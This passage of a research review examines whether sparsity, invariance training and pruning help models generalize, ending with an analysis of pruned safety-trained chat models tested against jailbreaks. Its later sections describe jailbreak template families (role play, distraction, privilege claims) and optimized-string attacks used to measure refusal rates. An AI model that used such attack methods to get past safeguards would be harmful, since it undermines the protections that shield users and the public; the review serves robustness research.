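The weights are non-zero only for the direct causes, and the features X may otherwise change in any way between environments. The method tests every possible set of features to see whether one regression on that set fits all environments equally well, and discards the sets that fail. It then returns the features that belong to every remaining set. If the test wrongly discards the true set of causes at most 5% of the time, the answer includes a false cause at most 5% of the time, because whenever the true set remains, every returned feature belongs to it.

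The answer is often sparse, but only because the method compares environments. With a single environment, the empty set passes the test, so the method returns no features. The method is also very cautious, because it keeps only the features that belong to every set that passes. In the three-cue example, each intent cue would pass on its own, so the method would again return nothing. The number of sets also doubles with each added feature, which makes an exhaustive search impractical for a neural network.

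### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced the search with a training objective, usually abbreviated IRM. They split a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment e. The objective is:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), such that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

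If a feature's reliability varies between environments, its best weight usually varies too, so no single classifier is best everywhere and the representation has to drop the feature. Because this nested problem is hard to solve, the practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × ‖gradient of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1‖² ]

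The gradient is zero when no slight rescaling of the model's output would reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

One of their examples shows that invariance and sparsity can select different features. A cause X₁ produces the target, Y = X₁ + noise, and the target produces an effect, X₂ = Y + noise. The noise in X₂ has a variance of 1. X₁ and the noise in Y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. A regression on both features gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second, so X₂ fails the invariance requirement. But a sparse rule that may keep only one feature would keep X₂, which predicts Y with an error variance below 1, compared with 10 or 20 for X₁. The Lasso would favour X₂ too, although its penalty protects against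 bounded disturbances to the features.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time. They then coloured the images so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error over the pooled data, reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in testing. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% in testing.

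### How many environments invariance needs

Two environments were enough there because the images had one spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) covers the general case. It proves that, for linear models with unlimited data from each environment, the best solution to the IRM objective uses only invariant features if and only if there are more environments than spurious features.

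With too few environments, a learner can combine the spurious features into one feature whose best weight is the same in every training environment. The combination must satisfy one equation per environment and has one unknown per spurious feature, so a solution generally exists as long as there are no more environments than spurious features. The combined feature satisfies the invariance constraint and lowers the training loss, but it can fail in other environments.

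For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the ideal invariant one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a predictor from ordinary training, and it is almost always wrong if the spurious correlations reverse there. A low IRM loss therefore does not guarantee invariance, but the construction does not show how often training finds such a predictor.

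If a developer used attack families as environments for refusal training, the linear result would require more families than there are spurious features of wording, and there could be very many such features. An unseen family might also be distant enough from the training families for the nonlinear predictor to fail. The training families would also have to differ in the strength of their spurious correlations, because IRM depends on that variation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which studies IRM in text classification, varies this strength between its training sets for that reason.

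### What sparsity adds to an invariance signal

Sparsity can help with another weakness of IRM, which appears when data are limited. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider a linear model with more features than training examples. Such a model can fit every example exactly. The loss is then zero in every environment, and because no change to the classifier can reduce it, the invariance penalty is also zero. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, the model can fit every example without using any invariant feature, however varied the environments are.

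Their remedy, Sparse IRM, trains with the IRM loss but allows at most K non-zero weights in the representation throughout training. The idea is that a small enough network has no room for all the spurious and random features, so it has to use the invariant ones to reduce its loss. Zhou and colleagues gave a proof for the linear case, but Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found errors in it and proved a corrected version. Suppose that d features include k invariant ones, and that the learner may use at most k. With high probability, the invariant set has the lowest loss of all the allowed sets once the number of examples per environment reaches roughly

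(a polynomial in k) × log(number of environments × d)

Thousands of useless features therefore add little to the amount of data needed. But the proof also assumes that the spurious features behave differently across environments. Du and Banerjee show that without the invariance penalty, sparse training cannot isolate the invariant features even with unlimited data.

Both teams also separated the effects of sparsity and the IRMv1 penalty. They trained networks with and without each, then tested them in an environment where the spurious correlation had changed. The table gives test accuracy.

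| Data and source | Dense, ordinary training | Sparse, ordinary training | Dense, IRM | Sparse, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues | 22.6% | 23.5% | 60.2% | 73.6% |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds, Zhou and colleagues | 51.6% | 54.4% | 72.5% | 87.4% |
| Photographs joined to digits, Zhou and colleagues | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.3% | 63.9% |
| Photographs joined to digits, Du and Banerjee | 44.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 62.4% |

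Sparsity alone changed accuracy by between −0.1 and 2.8 percentage points. The invariance penalty alone added 8 to 38 points, and combining it with sparsity added another 10 to 15. Du and Banerjee tested sparsity only mildly, setting 12% of the weights to zero, but Zhou and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern. In a follow-up on Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to guess an image's colour from the first network's internal representation. The second network was right 89% of the time for dense IRM but only 50%, which is chance, for Sparse IRM.

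*Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) uses a small example to explain why sparsity and an invariance constraint work together. Some features in the example are pseudo-invariant, meaning that they look stable across the training environments but are not. A rule that has to satisfy only the invariance constraint will use these features alongside the truly invariant one. A rule that may use only one feature, but has no invariance constraint, may use an openly spurious feature because that gives the lowest training error. Sparsity is useful for choosing among features that already satisfy the invariance constraint.

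*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) traces the same failure of IRM to overfitting but addresses it with Bayesian inference instead of sparsity. On Zhou and colleagues' two larger image tasks, this method beat dense IRM but not Sparse IRM.

The usual way to prune a network is to delete its smallest weights, which uses no invariance signal. Pruning a language model this way most closely matches the condition that combined sparsity with ordinary training, where sparsity made almost no difference.

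### Subnetworks that generalize

A trained network might still contain a sparse part that generalizes better than the whole. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, found that even networks that rely on spurious correlations contain subnetworks that do not. They called this the functional lottery ticket hypothesis and proposed a method, Modular Risk Minimization, for selecting such a subnetwork.

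The existence of a good subnetwork is weak support for sparsity, because a network with a million weights has 2 to the power of a million subnetworks, and some are likely to do better under any particular shift. The three-cue vote also contains the rule that uses one intent cue. The difficulty is knowing which part to keep. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*, note that earlier work usually searches for the subnetwork with out-of-domain data. For refusal, this would mean choosing the subnetwork using attacks from outside the original training data, which would then no longer be unseen.

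Selection after training can also lower accuracy under a shift. Zhou and colleagues compared dense IRM with IRM combined with Modular Risk Minimization. On Colored MNIST with their widest network, adding Modular Risk Minimization raised test accuracy from 60.2% to 69.3%, but on the objects with coloured backgrounds it lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 58.4%. They attribute the drop to the initial dense training, which had already made the network depend on spurious and random features, so the pruning discarded invariant ones.

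Evidence from language models is even less favourable. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) examines subnetworks of pretrained language models and finds none that generalizes as well as the full model. It also tracks the model's effective size, which is the size of the smallest subnetwork within a few percentage points of the full model's accuracy. As the model learned to generalize, its effective size rose steeply on out-of-distribution data and stayed constant on in-distribution data. Generalization therefore depended on extra parts that the model did not need for the training distribution, and a developer who pruned by in-distribution accuracy would have no reason to keep them.

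### Learners that prefer the simple feature

So far, we have assumed that the sparse learner picks whichever feature predicts best, but real training also favours features that are easy to use. Arjovsky and colleagues give an extreme example where the target is a million times the cause, and the effect is at least a million times the target. Predicting the target from its cause takes weights of around a million, while predicting it from its effect takes weights of a millionth or less. If there are too few examples to tell the two rules apart, a learner with any preference for small weights will pick the spurious rule, which uses the effect.

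Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured this preference. They define a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. In one data set, each of 50 features could separate the two classes perfectly. The first needed only one threshold, but the classes alternated in five bands along each of the others, so those needed several. Trained networks used only the simple feature. Shuffling all the complex features between examples left the predictions unchanged, while shuffling the simple one reduced performance to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features. When images joined a digit to a photograph, the networks ignored the photograph, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

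The preference persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues added noise so that the simple feature could be right at most 95% of the time, while every complex feature was still perfect. The networks relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% in testing. When the data lacked the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

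Sparsity therefore helps only if the invariant cue ranks first by the standard the learner actually uses, which may be a mixture of accuracy and ease of detection. In the three-cue example, the learner should choose intent over a wording cue that is right 85% of the time in training, and the sparse rule then stays 90% accurate under attack. But if wording is much simpler to detect than intent, the learner may keep wording anyway, and its accuracy would then fall to 40%.

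Simplicity bias also weakens the case for dense models. The networks in these experiments kept all their weights, yet they relied on one feature out of 50 or more. A dense network can represent the majority vote, but ordinary training may not produce it. Ensembles of independently trained networks still ignored every complex feature, and so did adversarially trained networks. As in the earlier example with 100 features, relying on one feature when many carried signal let a small change to the input cause errors. The same change worked on many inputs and often transferred between architectures.

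Most of this evidence comes from data designed to contain one very simple feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias more rigorously and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model. Refusal training also starts from a pretrained model, which may already represent intent in a form as easy to use as wording. If so, simplicity bias would do less harm than in a network that learns every feature from scratch.

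In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained a set of similar models together and penalised them for being sensitive to the same parts of the input, so each model had to use different features to fit the data. This improved accuracy on biased image data and on unfamiliar visual domains. But Teney and colleagues also argue that examples from a single distribution cannot by themselves ensure generalization to others without extra information, such as data from several environments or counterfactual examples. For refusal, a counterfactual pair could be two prompts with nearly the same wording but opposite intent, which would show the learner that the wording cue is unreliable.

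## Experiments with pruned image and text classifiers under shift

Most experiments on whether pruning helps a network handle unfamiliar data use image classifiers. They usually train the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images of animals and objects in ten classes. They then usually test it on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to the test images at five levels of severity. A network trained only on clean images has not been trained on these corruptions, so they are a simple stand-in for unseen attacks. The experiments compare the pruned network with a dense one trained on the same images.

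### Pruned networks that beat dense ones

In early experiments, pruning made image classifiers less robust to shift. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, cite a case in which pruning lowered a network's accuracy on corrupted photographs by as much as 40%, although its accuracy on clean ones stayed high. They suspected the pruning method was at fault, so they pruned five architectures to between 50% and 95% weight sparsity with six methods, and trained five networks for each combination.

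Two of the methods are traditional and delete the smallest weights during or after a single training run. Two others use rewinding. They train the network fully, delete the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the learning rate (the step size of each training update) to an early value and train again, repeating this until the network is sparse enough. Learning-rate rewinding resets nothing else, while weight rewinding also returns the surviving weights to their early values. The last two methods, edge-popup and biprop, start from a random network and learn which weights to delete without ever training the weights themselves.

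Traditionally pruned networks were less accurate than dense networks on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity. Networks made with the other four methods were often more accurate than dense ones. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for ResNet-18, a standard image network, at 90% sparsity. Its rows are for networks trained on clean images, images with random noise added, or images altered by AugMix, which mixes several random distortions.

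| Training images | Dense | Learning-rate rewinding | Weight rewinding | Edge-popup | Biprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.7% | 76.1% | 74.3% | 76.0% | 74.6% |
| With added noise | 85.6% | 86.3% | 86.0% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| AugMix | 89.2% | 89.8% | 89.7% | 87.9% | 87.1% |

When trained on clean images, the best pruned network scored 2.4 percentage points higher than the dense one. Training the dense network with AugMix raised its score by 15.5 points. When the training images were varied, edge-popup and biprop did worse than dense training, and the advantage of learning-rate rewinding shrank to less than a point. That advantage was larger in a wider version of the network, where a model with 96% of its weights removed scored 91.2%, compared with 89.3% for the dense one. Diffenderfer and colleagues argue that pruning needs to start from a network with plenty of spare weights.

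The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The rewound networks used the ordinary ResNet-18, while the dense ones used a variant that performed slightly better, so the table may understate the benefit of rewinding. Rewinding also trains the network for much longer, which is a more serious difference.

### Pruned networks that lose more than their parents

In the same year, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, came to the opposite conclusion. They asked whether a shift in the data hurts a pruned network more than the dense network it came from, and measured

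(shifted error − ordinary error) for the pruned network − (shifted error − ordinary error) for the dense network

This measure subtracts the dense network's generalization gap from the sparse network's, counting classification errors instead of successful attacks, so it would be negative if pruning helped. For ResNet20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, it reached about 2 percentage points when individual weights were removed and 3 points when whole filters, which are groups of weights that detect one pattern, were removed. With more pruning, it tended to grow and became less predictable.

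Their other measure, prune potential, is the largest share of a network that one can remove while keeping its error within half a percentage point of the dense network's. The table compares prune potential on ordinary test images with its average over medium-severity corruptions. The first three networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and the last on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Network | Weights, ordinary images | Weights, corrupted images | Filters, ordinary images | Filters, corrupted images |
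|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet18 | 85.8% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 13.5% |

For some kinds of noise, the prune potential of ResNet20 fell almost to zero, so nearly any pruning reduced accuracy. These figures look more dramatic than the differences in error because prune potential depends on a strict threshold, and a network that loses 0.6 points fails it just like one that loses 20.

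The two papers therefore disagree about effects of two or three points. The pruning method cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Liebenwein and colleagues also pruned in rounds and replayed the original learning-rate schedule after each, much like the learning-rate rewinding that did best in *A Winning Hand*. Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that some of the starting networks were too small. WRN16-8, a wide network, fits that explanation, since its weight prune potential hardly fell under corruption. VGG16 fits less well, because it could also lose 98% of its weights on ordinary images, which suggests just as much spare capacity, yet its potential fell by 17 points under corruption.

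Experiments on text show a pattern like the one in *Lost in Pruning*. *The Heuristic Core* tested subnetworks of BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often fine-tune as a text classifier. It found that matching the full model took a larger subnetwork on out-of-distribution text, so less of the model could be pruned, as with a lower prune potential.

Liebenwein and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a test on unseen attacks. They added nine kinds of corruption to the images used for training and retraining, and held out the rest for testing. This made the pruned networks much more stable, but for some held-out corruptions the prune potential was still much lower or varied widely between runs. The test was also fairly easy, because noise, blur, weather and digital distortion each appeared in both training and testing. Liebenwein and colleagues expect larger losses from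 corruptions of a different type, and they advise against pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur in use.

Another of their findings suggests why pruning might do little to replace bad cues with good ones. They reduced images to the 10% of pixels that mattered most to a dense network's decision. Networks pruned from that dense network could still classify these fragments confidently, but a separately trained dense network could not. Pruning had left the original network's decision process largely intact, at least until it removed enough weights to reduce ordinary accuracy too. If a safety-trained model refuses based on wording, a pruned version may well do the same.

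### Why the sign of the effect varies

*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the researchers who wrote *A Winning Hand*, tested the six pruning methods on three architectures to look for a pattern in these results. Networks that do better on ordinary images usually do better on shifted ones too, so the researchers asked whether a pruned network was more accurate under shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict, which they call effective robustness.

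Whether pruning helped under shift depended on the architecture, the pruning method and the spatial frequency of the corruption. Low-frequency corruptions, such as changes in brightness, alter large areas of an image smoothly, while high-frequency corruptions, such as random noise, alter neighbouring pixels independently. On newly collected photographs and most low-frequency corruptions, ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well, and pruning made little further difference. Ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy under noise. Edge-popup and biprop made networks more resistant to noise, and in some cases networks with lower ordinary accuracy were more resistant.

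Fridovich-Keil and colleagues then tried to explain the differences with several measurements of each network. The norm of the Jacobian, which measures how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in its input, predicted them well only for networks pruned by rewinding, and only on medium-frequency corruptions. Robustness theory suggests it should matter more widely, because it is a local version of the Lipschitz constant. Other measurements, which tracked how smoothly a network's predictions change as one image blends into another, worked for some shifts but not others. No measurement was consistently the best explanation, or even a consistently strong one.

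The choice of weights to delete can affect accuracy less than the type of shift does. Wisell and Yasaei Sekeh (2024), in *Ghost-Connect Net*, compared several pruning rules on ResNet-18 at 20% sparsity. Accuracy was between 71% and 74% on images with altered colours and geometry, about 24% on images with noise and blur, and about 14% on images with altered lighting and hidden patches. Changing the pruning rule changed accuracy by at most four points on any of these shifts.

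### Fewer weights or longer training

The rewinding methods in *A Winning Hand* need ten rounds of pruning and retraining to reach 90% sparsity. This takes about 1,640 passes through the training data, compared with 160 for the dense network. The extra training alone could explain the gain.

Diffenderfer and colleagues examined part of this question at 95% sparsity by adding the method's steps one at a time. Traditional pruning followed by longer fine-tuning reached 70.9% accuracy on corrupted images. Rewinding the learning rate raised this to 72.6%, still below the dense network's 73.7%. Only pruning in four or more rounds raised accuracy to at least 75%. This shows that repeated rounds matter, but each round both removes weights and adds training. The comparison lacks a dense network that goes through the same rounds and keeps all its weights, which would help separate these effects.

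Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) ran that control in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, but they measured accuracy on ordinary test images, not under shift. They repeated the full learning-rate-rewinding procedure on a VGG-16 network without removing any weights. The resulting dense networks were as accurate as the pruned ones at every sparsity that left more than 1% of the weights. On clean data, then, the usual benefit of this kind of pruning came from the extra training.

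The result changed when some of the training images had random wrong labels. Pruning VGG-16 to its best sparsity improved test accuracy by 5.2 percentage points with 15% wrong labels, and by 34.6 points with 60%. Training the dense network for longer did not match these gains. The pruned network still fitted most of the correctly labelled images but left many of the wrong labels unlearned. Making the dense network narrower had a similar effect, so the benefit came from having fewer weights and did not require pruning.

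This is pruning as regularization, the standard treatment for overfitting. It fits with Bubeck and Sellke's law, under which a small model becomes very sensitive only if it fits the noise in its labels. It suggests that pruning might help refusal training if annotators had labelled many borderline requests inconsistently. But a jailbreak exploits a cue that is correct throughout the training data and fails later. Such a cue produces no wrong labels for this kind of regularization to keep the model from fitting.

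Dynamic sparse training requires no more computation than dense training. It starts with a sparse network and regularly replaces weak connections with new ones elsewhere. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared three such methods with dense training on nine combinations of network and corrupted data, some of which involved videos or a transformer. Sparse training did better in 26 of the 27 comparisons and tied in the other, but most gains were below one percentage point. The largest was 2.7 points, for a video classifier (from 53.6% to 56.3%).

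Wu and colleagues also offer evidence of a mechanism. Filtering high-frequency detail out of the test images reduced the sparse networks' accuracy less than the dense networks', while filtering out low-frequency information reduced both about equally. The sparse networks had apparently learned to rely less on fine detail, which also explains why their advantage was greatest on noise. This result is the closest of all the image experiments to what the sparsity hypothesis predicts, since the sparse networks dropped a fragile cue and kept a more robust one. But the networks were only mildly sparse. Six of the nine comparisons used 10% sparsity and three used 40%, and the summary reports only one chosen level for each.

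### A common cause for prunable and robust networks

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) suggests that sparsity and robustness can appear together without either causing the other. The researchers trained networks on images that contain an easy spurious cue and a harder invariant one. In their version of Colored MNIST, for example, a digit's colour matches its label in 97.5% of the training images but doesn't predict the label in the test images. They varied the learning rate and measured accuracy on the test images and how much of that accuracy remained when they deleted between 10% and 90% of the network.

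Both rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The pattern also held for a transformer trained on photographs of faces. Larger learning rates matched or outperformed the other settings tested, including an L1 penalty on the weights.

Their explanation starts from simplicity bias, which leads a network to learn the easy cue first. At that stage it gets the few images that contradict the cue wrong. A large learning rate makes the network's scores grow quickly, so it is soon confidently wrong about them, and the usual training loss punishes confident errors heavily. If the right and wrong answers differ by a score of m, the loss is

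log(1 + e^m) for a wrong answer, and log(1 + e^−m) for a right one

Suppose that 2.5% of the images contradict the cue. They account for about 10% of the total loss when m is 1 and about 95% when m is 5. At m = 5, nearly all of the loss therefore pushes the network to stop using the cue. In the experiments, test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that such images reached during training. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues say that this is still far from a complete explanation.

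This finding may also explain part of the apparent benefit of pruning in *A Winning Hand*, because rewinding returns the learning rate to a high value in every round. This is a conjecture, since *A Winning Hand* tested corruptions, whereas the finding concerns spurious cues. It would fit the results of Zhou and colleagues, who found that sparsity without an invariance penalty did almost nothing against spurious cues.

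The mechanism also needs some training examples that contradict the cue. If every harmful request in a refusal data set is bluntly worded, the set contains no such examples, so a larger learning rate would have nothing to amplify.

### Deliberate attacks and sparse activations

Random corruption is a weaker test than an attack. Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks*, pruned ResNet-18 with eight methods and attacked it with small image changes chosen to cause errors. Almost all the methods improved accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel slightly (an L∞ limit), but not when the overall size of the change was limited (an L2 limit). The theory of linear classifiers allows for this difference. On randomly corrupted images, most of the methods only preserved the dense network's accuracy.

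They also searched a trained dense network for subnetworks with half of its weights. The dense network classified 19.9% of attacked images correctly. A subnetwork selected using attacked images reached 72.9%, but the attack was then no longer unseen. A second subnetwork, selected to be unsure about unfamiliar kinds of image, reached 60.2% without using any attacked images in its selection. However, its confidence was worse at separating clean images from attacked ones, with an AUROC of 0.647 compared with 0.795 for the dense network.

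These attacks took only a single step in the direction that seemed to increase the error most. A network can survive such an attack because that direction is misleading, even though a stronger attack would find a harmful change nearby.

Two defences built on sparse activations had this weakness. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of a network's neurons on each input but tends to keep the most active ones. K-winners-take-all keeps only the k most active neurons in each layer. Both defences looked robust in their first tests but failed once researchers designed attacks specifically for them. Random pruning in the first and abrupt switching in the second had made it hard for standard attacks to work out how to change the input, but changes that fooled the networks still existed. A sparse refusal mechanism could also look more robust than it is if researchers tested it only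 with attacks developed for dense models.

### From corrupted images to disguised requests

The image experiments show that removing weights does not always improve generalization across methods, networks and shifts. They cannot rule out a benefit for refusal, because jailbreaks differ from image corruptions in several ways.

Corruption damages an image regardless of its content, whereas a jailbreak keeps the request intelligible and changes the cues that refusal depends on, and an attacker can keep trying until one version works. The clearest advantage of sparse image networks is that they rely less on fine detail, which has no obvious counterpart in language. A language model might be robust to odd spellings as a sparse image network is to noise, but attacks that use persuasion or put the request in the past tense change the meaning or framing of a whole sentence.

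The image classifiers also differ from chat models in how they were trained. Most of them learned one task from the start, and pruning removed weights that served that task. A chat model learns refusal late in training, after it has learned a great deal else, so pruning could damage refusal and leave the ability to answer harmful requests intact. Only experiments on safety-trained models can test whether this happens.

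Sparse image networks usually gained or lost two or three points under corruption. An effect that small would barely change the gap of about 58 points between familiar and unseen attacks that plain refusal training left in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Varied training data also helped the image networks far more than pruning did.

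## Experiments with pruned safety-trained language models

Pruning a chat model after its safety training can strengthen its refusals, weaken them or leave them mostly unchanged. The main positive result comes from *Pruning for Protection*, in which Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) deleted up to 30% of the weights in some layers of three chat models without retraining them. One model refused noticeably more jailbreaks at 20% sparsity.

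### How WANDA chooses weights

Hasan and colleagues used WANDA (pruning by weights and activations), a common method for large language models because it is quick and needs no retraining. Each weight in a layer connects one input to one output. WANDA gives the weight between input j and output i the score

score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖₂

where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the L2 norm of the values that input j takes over a sample of text, called the calibration set. For each output, the method deletes the chosen percentage of incoming weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.8 on an input with a norm of 0.5 scores 0.4, while a weight of 0.3 on an input with a norm of 2 scores 0.6. Magnitude pruning, which looks only at the size of the weights, would delete the second of these first, but WANDA would delete the first.

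The score estimates how much a weight matters on the calibration text. If that text is ordinary web prose, it contains few refusals, so the score does little to protect weights that matter mainly for refusing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, argue that pruning therefore breaks up the parts of a model that produce refusals and leaves its fluency intact. The hypothesis is plausible, but their experiments vary quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, rather than pruning.

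### Refusals at 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity

Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful tasks in five categories, such as cybercrime and hate speech, and inserted each into ten handwritten jailbreak templates, for a total of 2,250 prompts. Four of the templates use role play, three shift the model's attention to another task, and three claim special privileges. The models were LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, each with 7 billion parameters. Only LLaMA-2 Chat had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

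A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the answers and counted any attempt at the task as a successful jailbreak, even if the answer was wrong or irrelevant. This rule suits tests of pruned models because it doesn't count a model as safe merely for being too damaged to answer properly. The judge made no mistakes on 59 validation examples, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%.

Pruning raised LLaMA-2 Chat's refusal rate by an average of 8.5% across the five categories. The rate rose until sparsity reached 20%, then declined, and at 30% the model was less safe than the original. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, the least safe before pruning, hardly changed. Hasan and colleagues conclude that pruning helps most when a model has had thorough safety training, but three models that differ in many other ways are too few to establish this.

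These sparsity figures cover only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Attention layers hold about a third of LLaMA-2's weights, so the best setting removed about 6% of the whole model. Mistral has smaller attention layers, so the same setting removed less than 4% of its weights, which may partly explain why it changed so little.

It is doubtful that the attacks were unseen. Nobody outside Meta knows which attacks the company used to train LLaMA-2 Chat, and role-play jailbreaks were already common at the time. Hasan and colleagues also used jailbreak prompts to compare pruning the attention layers, the other main layers and all layers together. Pruning 20% of the attention weights worked best, but because they chose this setting partly by its results on those prompts, the prompts are not a held-out test of it. The main results also omit the refusal rate for the 225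 tasks when asked without a jailbreak, which is needed to calculate the generalization gap.

Loss of ability probably does not explain the gain. At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2 Chat's score fell from 48.3% to 47.5% on MMLU and from 19.7% to 18.2% on school mathematics, and its ability to find facts in a long document was almost unchanged. These benchmarks would not detect whether the pruned model refuses because it has become worse at following a template's elaborate instructions. However, in the one example Hasan and colleagues print, the pruned model kept up the persona specified in the template and still refused.

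### Two further tests of the same models

Hasan and colleagues ran two more attacks on LLaMA-2 Chat. The first was the automated search for an optimised string of characters. They ran the search separately on each pruned model, so this test was adaptive, but they used only ten requests. In the second, they put requests from AdvBench, a public collection, into their own templates.

| Attention weights removed | Optimised strings: successes out of 10 | AdvBench in templates: failures to refuse out of 5,720 |
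|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 21 |
| 10% | 5 | 16 |
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 30% | 0 | 25 |
| 40% | 4 | Not tested |

Hasan and colleagues treat the zero successes at 30% sparsity as a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.03). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives about 0.09, and this was the best of four comparisons. At 40% sparsity, the success count was back to 4. They suggest that the benefit peaks at a higher sparsity here because a stronger attack requires stronger regularization, but chance explains the pattern just as well.

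The AdvBench differences are also small enough to be chance. If the unpruned model and the 20% model were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur in about 30% of cases with 35 failures. The model pruned to 30% sparsity had the most AdvBench failures, even though the automated attack never succeeded against it.

The AdvBench result also makes the original gain harder to interpret. The unpruned LLaMA-2 Chat refused 99.6% of these prompts, although the same templates had often worked with the 225 tasks. The requests must therefore account for much of the difference in refusal rates. AdvBench requests are mostly blunt, while the 225 tasks include some that Hasan and colleagues graded as low in severity. A pruned model that had become slightly more cautious about borderline requests would show the same gain without recognising disguised requests any better. Testing it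 on harmless requests that look suspicious would help to separate the two explanations, but the study did not measure over-refusal.

### Attention, surprise and regularization

Hasan and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for how pruning might help, the first two from LLaMA-2 Chat alone. They begin with attention. When a model processes a token, it spreads its attention over that token and the earlier ones, with weights that add up to 1. Pruning made this distribution more concentrated, an effect that levelled off at 20% sparsity. They then looked at where the tokens of the harmful task directed their attention:

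share = attention from task tokens to task tokens / all attention from task tokens

The share rose with pruning and peaked at 20% sparsity, as refusals did. This fits the idea that the template distracts a pruned model less. But the experiment covered only four levels of sparsity, so two unrelated curves could easily peak at the same one. Mistral would have been a useful control. If its attention also became more concentrated but its refusals did not increase, concentration alone could not explain the gain.

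The second kind of evidence is perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Hasan and colleagues compared harmful tasks that had equal perplexity under the original model and the 20% sparse model. When the tasks were placed inside jailbreak templates, their perplexity was higher under the sparse model. The researchers interpret this as a heightened ability to detect text from outside the training distribution. A simpler reading is that pruning damages a model's predictions most on unusual text, because the calibration set contains little of it. The sparse model was slightly worse on Wikipedia text too, with perplexity rising from 6.94 to 7.16. At 30% sparsity it rose to 7.26 but refusals fell, so higher perplexity does not reliably lead to more refusals.

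The proposed cause of both effects is regularization, which Jin and colleagues had observed when pruning image networks trained on noisy labels. But they retrained the networks after each round of pruning, which could produce a different solution, whereas WANDA only removes weights from a trained model.

To support the regularization account, Hasan and colleagues simulated linear regression with correlated features. They fitted the weights on 1,000 examples, deleted the 30% of weights with the lowest WANDA scores and measured the error on new examples. The error fell in most of the 12 settings, usually by very little. In one setting with 200 features, it went from 262.35 to 262.27. They describe this as better generalization across domain shifts, but by their description the training and test examples come from the same process with the same true weights, so there is no shift.

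The reported errors also do not match that description. With 20 features and a noise variance of 0.04, ordinary regression on 1,000 examples should have an average test error of about 0.041, but the reported error is 1.48. The paper may have left out a step of the simulation. As published, the simulation does not support the claim that pruning helps under a shift.

### Five newer models

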